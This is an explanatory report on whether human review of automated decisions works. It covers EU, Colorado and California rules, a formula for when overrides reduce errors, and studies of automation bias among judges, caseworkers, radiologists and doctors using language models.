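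The bill does not define "default". On a narrow reading, the reviewer defaults only if she accepts the output without considering the case. On a wider reading, she also defaults if she considers the case but follows the output whenever she is unsure. The difference would matter if the cleaner's employer never answered the telephone. Under the wider reading, the caseworker would have to ask whether the evidence justified a suspension without the model's recommendation. The wider reading seems better, because an output that the reviewer follows whenever she is unsure is a default in the usual sense.

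Either way, the Colorado bill requires the reviewer not to over-rely on outputs, which is more than Article 14(4)(b) requires. Under the European rule, the provider must enable the reviewer to stay aware of her tendency to over-rely. A reviewer's state of mind will be hard to prove, although the Colorado bill also requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, records showing compliance.

A Californian business comes under the state's rules on automated decisions if its human involvement fails to meet three conditions: the person must interpret the output, analyse it with other information and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's definition instead determines whether a business has given an affected person the review she asked for.

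| What the reviewer needs | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Required | Required | Required |
| Understanding of the output | Capacities, limitations and correct interpretation | Intended use, limitations, input categories and main factors | Ability to interpret and use it |
| Evidence besides the output | Not specified | Relevant, available primary evidence | Other relevant information |
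| Resistance to automation bias | Must be able to stay aware of it | Must not default to the output | Not specified |
| Training | Required | Required | Not specified |
| Minimum time per case | None | None | None |
| Share of errors to catch | None | None | None |

### Time, results and the cost of disagreeing

A single legal minimum for review time would be hard to justify. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. But an agency can time its own reviews. If checking a suspension with an employer takes half an hour, a caseworker with five suspensions a day needs two and a half hours. If her manager allows one hour, she can check only two. "Necessary support" in Article 26 could include time, but the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

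The laws also do not specify how many wrong outputs reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. Gaube and colleagues would judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harms rarer and less severe, while Sterz and colleagues judge it by the reviewer's situation. If five well-trained caseworkers missed most of the wrong suspensions, Sterz and colleagues could fairly reply that the caseworkers must have lacked knowledge or attention after all, but then nobody can confirm the four conditions without looking at results. Results are also hard to measure, because the agency would need to know which suspensions were wrong, and appeals reveal only the ones that somebody contested.

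Penalties for disagreeing with the system get even less attention. A law can give a caseworker authority to override the system without stopping her manager from counting overrides against her. The EDPS notes that reviewers may hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues expect that having to justify her conduct may make a reviewer more careful. But if she must file a report only when she overrides, she may approve an output she doubts because she can't explain in writing what is wrong with it. The agency could remove this bias by asking for a short reason for approvals too, although this would take more of her time.

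Reviewers also respond to what they think their employer wants. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. A caseworker faces a similar conflict if she has a target for reducing overpayments and is also supposed to protect claimants from wrong suspensions.

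### What employers told the ICO

An employer may believe that it has meaningful review when it does not. The ICO, the British regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about how they automate recruitment for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. The employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. It also surveyed the public, who generally accepted the automated filtering of CVs but were warier of tools that profile people, such as online behavioural assessments.

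Most employers said they used automated tools only to support decisions, according to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge. The ICO concluded that many of them were likely making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* adds that human involvement was particularly limited in shortlisting.

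Shortlisting shows how this mistake can arise. A tool scores the applicants, and those with high scores may be interviewed by the hiring manager. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that an application scoring below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter can review it. The hiring manager can truthfully say that she considers every candidate she is sent and that no machine has ever hired anyone. But she cannot change the outcome for applicants below the threshold, because she never learns that they applied. At the benefits agency, this would be like having caseworkers review the 9,500 recommended payments while the 500 suspensions were issued without review.

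The ICO also told employers that provide meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates at the same stage. If a recruiter advances a few low-scoring applicants whose names she recognises, the others have still had no review.

The study is good evidence that an employer's description of its own process is unreliable, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is, since the employers were volunteers and the ICO says only "likely". Employers that agree to talk to a regulator are probably more confident than most that they comply, so the problem may be worse among the rest. The finding also covers only how employers arranged their decisions, not how many applicants they wrongly rejected.

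### The job from the reviewer's side

Even a reviewer with authority and good information may not know what she is supposed to do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with twelve people who had marked students' work in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. They were told that university regulations required a human to oversee the system.

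Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They realised they could not finish this way, and described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old marking habits. On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those where a harsh mark might make a student fail. Participants' aims also affected how they felt. One who looked for undeserved marks felt bad about taking them away, while another in the same group, who tried to save students from failing because of an error, had a better experience than the rest.

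The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into the system's abilities and reasoning, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other reviewers or with the AI system itself. Their paper designs included filters, confidence scores, reminders to take breaks, a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues, and a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may make reviewers feel more connected but also increase bias. The workshops were small and did not test whether the new interfaces helped anyone find more errors.

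Marking every answer again is an inefficient way to oversee a system, but it is close to what Colorado requires when an affected person asks for review. A student who has failed wants somebody to read her answer, and the cleaner wants somebody to look at her payslip. The agency therefore needs to tell its caseworkers whether they are checking the model or deciding the claim, and give them enough time to do it.

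Two of the groups left out the choice between "accept" and "reject" for each test and kept only a button to finish the whole task, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to mark everything again. This may suit exam marking, where someone can correct a mark before it counts. Removing the "approve" button for suspensions would put the agency under a veto rule, so a suspension would take effect even if no one opened the file.

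## When the power to override improves decisions

A reviewer with authority, information and time can still make decisions worse, because she can overturn correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Whether her power to override helps depends on how often the model is wrong and how well she can tell its wrong outputs from its correct ones.

### Errors after review

Take a decision with only two possible results, such as paying or suspending a claim. Three quantities determine how many decisions are wrong after review:

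- *e* is the model's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *h* is the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers catch and overturn.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn.

Because there are only two options, overturning a wrong output always produces the right decision, and overturning a correct output always produces a wrong one. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *h* of the model's errors, which leaves *e*(1 − *h*). They also spoil a share *f* of its correct outputs, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore:

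*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate is simply *e*. Review lowers it only if:

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

In other words, reviewers must correct more errors than they introduce, so more than half of their overrides must be right.

Suppose caseworkers at the fictional agency review all 10,000 claims in a month. They catch half of the model's errors and wrongly overturn 5 per cent of its correct outputs. The table gives the results for two models, again with invented numbers.

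| | Model wrong in 10% of claims | Model wrong in 2% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors that caseworkers miss | 500 | 100 |
| Correct outputs that they overturn | 450 | 490 |
| Errors after review | 950 | 590 |

The caseworkers' review removes only 50 errors with the weaker model and almost triples the number of errors with the better one. The agency should still prefer the better model, since it leaves 590 errors after review rather than 950. But if the agency cares only about the number of errors, it should use the better model without this review.

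### Why a better model needs more selective reviewers

As a model improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could wrongly overturn. If caseworkers catch half the errors of a model that is wrong in 10 per cent of claims, they can wrongly overturn up to one correct output in 18 before review adds more errors than it removes. If the model is wrong in only 2 per cent of claims, the limit is one in 98. The caseworkers in the example wrongly overturn one in 20, so their review reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than one claim in 11.

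This calculation assumes that caseworkers are equally good at reviewing both models, which is unlikely. Suppose the agency improves its model by adding pay periods to the payroll feed. Caseworkers may have been good at spotting extra paydays but may miss the errors that remain, such as a wage that the employer reported wrongly. Then *h* falls along with *e*. Caseworkers may also learn that the new model is more reliable and override it less, which would lower both *h* and *f*. Review that worked with the old model therefore may not work with the new one.

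The agency could lower *f* by allowing the caseworker to override an output only when she has evidence against it, such as a payslip, and not just a hunch. The rule would also lower *h*, because she would have to approve some wrong suspensions when an employer doesn't answer the telephone. With the better model, the rule could easily do more good than harm, since most of the harm from review comes from overturning correct outputs.

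### Unequal harms and reasons outside the model

The formula counts every error equally. In the earlier example, caseworkers cancelled 10 wrong suspensions and 20 sound ones. The 10 errors they corrected could have left people unable to pay their rent, while the 20 they introduced were payments to people who were not entitled to them. If a wrong suspension does more than twice as much harm as a wrong payment, the review reduced harm even though it increased the number of errors. The agency cannot determine from its data how much worse a wrong suspension is, so someone with the authority to set policy has to decide.

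The formula also assumes that the model's prediction answers the question the caseworker has to decide. Suppose the law lets the agency go on paying a claimant who is in hospital and can't send in documents. A model that predicts overpayments may have no information about this. If the caseworker continues the payments, the formula may count her decision as overturning a correct output, although she applied the law properly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) makes a similar point about child protection. A risk score is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate a family, so a worker may trust the score and still have good reason not to follow it.

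### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and her colleagues studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to send reports of abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave the workers a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

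A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such a fault on purpose. It let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced, using a dataset of 11,802 reports that ran to December 2017.

When a case was labelled mandatory, workers sent it for investigation 66 per cent of the time, but only 57 per cent of the time when the label was mistaken. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. These choices seem to have been sound. When social workers investigated the families with understated scores, they accepted more than half of them for services,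 compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

The workers could do this because they had information the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the original records, which were correct even where the tool had read a zero. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

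The result is encouraging, but workers still sent on more than half of the cases with a mistaken "mandatory" label. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway. Workers also showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high outside the highest range. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection and supports the more general conclusion that an algorithm can improve decisions even when workers do not follow its predictions automatically.

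### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. It examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges released 54 per cent of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations.

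It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is close to the rate for that whole group. The researchers extended this pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below each score had been released. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look better or worse merely for being stricter or more lenient.

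On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. If a reviewer overturns wrong and correct outputs at the same rate (*h* = *f*), review helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the tool did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone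 had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The possibility that the judges had good reasons the tool ignored is a weaker objection here than in child protection, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released someone out of sympathy may have done a good thing, but she went beyond what the law told her to consider. The results were also similar when misconduct meant only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes.

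The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones, even with an average of about 600 cases each, so it would be hard to limit overrides to those judges. A caseworker at the benefits agency, who handles 100 suspensions a month, would need six months to handle that many cases.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The PSA rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one, and a local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge received the PSA in a randomly chosen set of cases and decided the others without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's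 interim data.

Seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the PSA alone would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated how this comparison depends on the harm of needless cash bail relative to that of a mistaken release. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the judge alone does better than the PSA alone when needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

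This seems to contradict the study by Angelova and colleagues, in which the tool beat most judges. The two studies covered different tools and courts, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the tool at the same release rate, so excessive harshness could not count against the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, and their main fault was being too harsh. A score can rank people well even if its threshold for recommending bail is badly set. Judges can correct for a bad threshold one case at a time, but it would be more efficient for a manager to change it.

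In Utah, the judges were harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a similar trial in four counties, where judges decided from the file without a hearing. Cases in which the PSA recommended release but the judge set cash bail made up 46.1 per cent of all cases where judges saw the PSA, and 52.7 per cent of those where the researchers calculated it but withheld it. Seeing the PSA therefore seems to have made judges somewhat more lenient. Whether this improved their decisions depends on how one values each outcome, and the decisions made with the PSA look better the more harm one thinks cash bail does.

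Imai and colleagues also question what counts as an error. An ordinary risk score predicts whether a defendant will offend if released, but not whether cash bail would prevent it. Suppose two defendants would both offend if released, and cash bail would stop only the first. Both would get the same risk score, so a judge who releases the second appears to have made a mistake, even though bail would not have prevented the offence. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which take account of what would happen under each possible decision, although they have not built one for courts to use.

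A review of research on AI and judges, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But effects can differ between groups even when the average is small. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect but some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

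### What an override rate shows

An agency can easily count its overrides, but to calculate *h* and *f* it must find out which outputs were wrong. The override rate, *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*, combines good and bad overrides, so the same rate can occur with very different results. In each row of this invented example, caseworkers override 500 of 10,000 outputs (5 per cent).

| | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors after review |
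|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen overrides | 600 | 450 | 50 | 200 |
| Random overrides | 600 | 30 | 470 | 1,040 |
| Poor model, only obvious errors overridden | 2,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |

In the last row, every override is correct, but three-quarters of the model's errors go uncorrected. A manager who checked only the overrides would think these caseworkers were excellent.

The Dane County trial makes it possible to separate deference from ordinary agreement. The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 25 per cent after seeing it, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The benefits agency could measure ordinary agreement by hiding the recommendation on a random sample of files and counting how often caseworkers reach the same result.

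Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. In Kentucky, the economist Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the prediction behind it stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges may have felt less exposed to blame when they followed the recommendation. If so, fewer overrides would show only that agreeing had become safer for judges.

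Overrides were rare in Poland's system for profiling the unemployed, where some managers discouraged them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks kept the computer's result in just over 99 cases in 100, mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail. According to the German research institute HIIG, the system put 33 per cent of the unemployed in the third of its three categories. People in that category risked being written off as not worth investing in.

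The low rate does not mean the profiles were accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the algorithm did not meet basic methodological standards. Its data about unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

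An override rate this low limits how many errors review could have corrected. If the algorithm put one person in ten in the wrong category, clerks who changed fewer than one result in 100 corrected at most a tenth of its errors. A high rate does not show that review works, because reviewers may be overriding the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Such monitoring would be poor control even if people intervened often.

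To estimate *h* and *f*, the agency has to re-examine a random sample of files against the original evidence, including files where the caseworker accepted the output. The person who does this should not know what the caseworker decided. The sample also needs to be large, because errors can be rare among accepted outputs. In the first row of the table, the 9,500 accepted outputs contain 150 errors, so a random sample of 200 of them would include only about three.

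### Outputs that people can adjust

If an output is a number, reviewers may be able to adjust it instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied whether this makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. Participants were paid according to how well they forecast, and could choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when they could make only very limited changes, and they forecast better as a result.

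Participants could gain just by using the algorithm instead of rejecting it, because algorithms of this kind usually forecast better than people do. Their gains therefore do not show that their adjustments improved the algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the same research as evidence that people will knowingly give up some accuracy in return for some control. A small loss from adjustment is worth accepting only if people would otherwise ignore a good forecast.

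The benefits agency's final decision is either to pay or to suspend, but a caseworker could adjust the income figure behind it. If she entered that the cleaner is paid every four weeks, the system could recalculate the cleaner's income and withdraw the recommendation to suspend. The agency would also have a record of the error, which it could use to find other claimants with the same pay pattern.

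Limiting how much caseworkers can adjust a model's figures protects good estimates from bad adjustments, but it also prevents caseworkers from correcting large errors. If the agency let them change the income figure by at most 10 per cent, the cleaner would still appear to have earned far more than she declared, because the model counted twice her usual wage. Such a limit would suit a model whose errors are small, but here the caseworker would still need the power to reject the figure altogether.

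## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs, and what reduces it

Review reduces errors only if reviewers catch enough of the model's wrong outputs. Professionals often miss them, sometimes in cases they had already decided correctly without the model. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

### Wrong ratings in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

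| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The exact figures may not carry over to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated. Its error rate, 12 in 40, was also high. Radiologists might soon stop trusting a real tool that was wrong so often, but they might be even less prepared for the rare errors of a better one.

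A wrong output can also make people look less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI sometimes failed to mark a cancer. In these cases, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Readers also looked at the images less often and for less time.

Experience may protect people better in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are safe from being misled by AI.

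### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information a person receives. If a caseworker at the fictional benefits agency sees the AI's answer, "suspend", before she opens the cleaner's payslip, she needs a reason to reject that answer. She would start from the cleaner's ordinary wage if she read the payslip first.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice. They divide the change in a person's estimate by the gap between the advice and her first estimate:

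weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI suggests 60 per cent and she settles on 50. Her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that giving advice a weight of 0.5 is generally reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Moving towards an output is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it is a problem when people move as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

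In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. The AI's figure influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did. The AI made the estimates more accurate overall, but experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after bad advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

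These rates suggest a smaller effect than the mammography results, but they measure something narrower. Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct judgements that experts then abandoned, while Dratsch and colleagues looked at all ratings made after a wrong suggestion, including some that radiologists might have got wrong anyway.

People may follow bad advice from colleagues as readily as bad advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, led by Gaube, in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. Warning reviewers about AI may therefore address only part of the problem.

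### Rare errors, little time and the cost of disagreeing

Checking feels less worthwhile when errors are rare. Suppose 30 of the agency's 500 recommended suspensions are wrong, and checking each one by phoning the employer takes half an hour. Checking all 500 would take 250 hours, or about eight hours for each error found. If a better model made five errors, each would take 50 hours to find. A caseworker who stopped calling would then still be right 99 per cent of the time, and she would rarely learn of her mistakes.

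A run of correct outputs can also weaken people's ability to notice a wrong one. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Inattention can set in quickly. *The Parliament Magazine* cites the self-driving car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent, and it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

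Time pressure has a less consistent effect. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. Under the limit, the experts did not abandon correct estimates more often, but their errors were larger and they gave the AI's figure more weight. Other studies are split on whether people rely more or less on automation when they are short of time.

Reviewers may also approve an output to avoid the paperwork or disapproval that can follow an override. Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for an employee to rely on the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Experiments with invented cases may underestimate the effect of these pressures, because participants usually have no manager and no career at stake.

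### Doctors using language models

Large language models can make a wrong answer sound well reasoned. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

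Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who also received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would be about twice as large. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

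A trial with real patients gives a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance and found no systematic difference. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

### Professionals who rejected good advice

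Reviewers can also reject outputs that they should accept, as in the experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which professionals put company interests ahead of fairness. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task.

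About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of system they had.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion (reluctance to use an algorithm's advice) rather than automation bias.

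The recommendations still changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. A biased system can evidently shift decisions even when people often disagree with it. The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but the warning did not prevent it.

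A general instruction to trust the model less could easily lead the benefits agency's caseworkers to reject more of its correct recommendations without catching many more of the wrong ones. A remedy has to help them distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference roughly in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

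The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46. If the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

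Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the results for the bail judges, most of whom did worse than the tool they overrode.

Results also varied with the type of task. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on average when people chose between fixed options, such as paying or suspending, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could not be distinguished from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the work to people and AI in advance. These showed a similar average gain, which could also have been due to chance.

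It is a demanding test of oversight to require that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this test from two more modest aims, which are taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors. Caseworkers at the benefits agency may be more likely to pass the test than participants in most laboratory studies, but only if they telephone employers.

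### Explanations and displayed confidence

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations, which are meant to help reviewers see where the system went wrong, made no significant difference to the results of human-AI combinations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

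A newer experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), had more favourable results. In it, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some had no AI support, while others saw a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

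But the reasoning does not seem to have helped them reject errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the bare output. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice 80 per cent of the time. Part of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not. The reasoning also gave radiologists about three times as much to read as the bare output.

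Explanations work best when they make an output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone, and other research in which they increased it. The explanation "Payroll earnings are double the declared amount" sounds convincing but gives the caseworker nothing to check, whereas "Two payments, on 1 and 29 March" lets her see the four-week gap.

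Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect from displaying the system's confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a better result from a different signal. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light.

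Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The score covered both good and bad recommendations, so the gain already accounts for any good advice they rejected. But the trial tested both signals together, so it cannot show which one helped. The case ratings were an average from three other language models, so they are closer to a second opinion than to a system's confidence in its own output. If all three models misread irregular paydays in the same way, the cleaner's wrong suspension would get a green light.

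### Deciding first, pausing and training

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the output counters anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

Whether this order produces better decisions overall is less certain. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but clinicians working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

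The main drawback is the time the reviewer needs to work through the case herself. The agency's five caseworkers might manage this for the 500 suspensions, but doing it for all 10,000 claims, at half an hour each, would take each caseworker 50 hours a day. A reviewer may also stick to a wrong first answer. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, which helps only when the confidence is justified.

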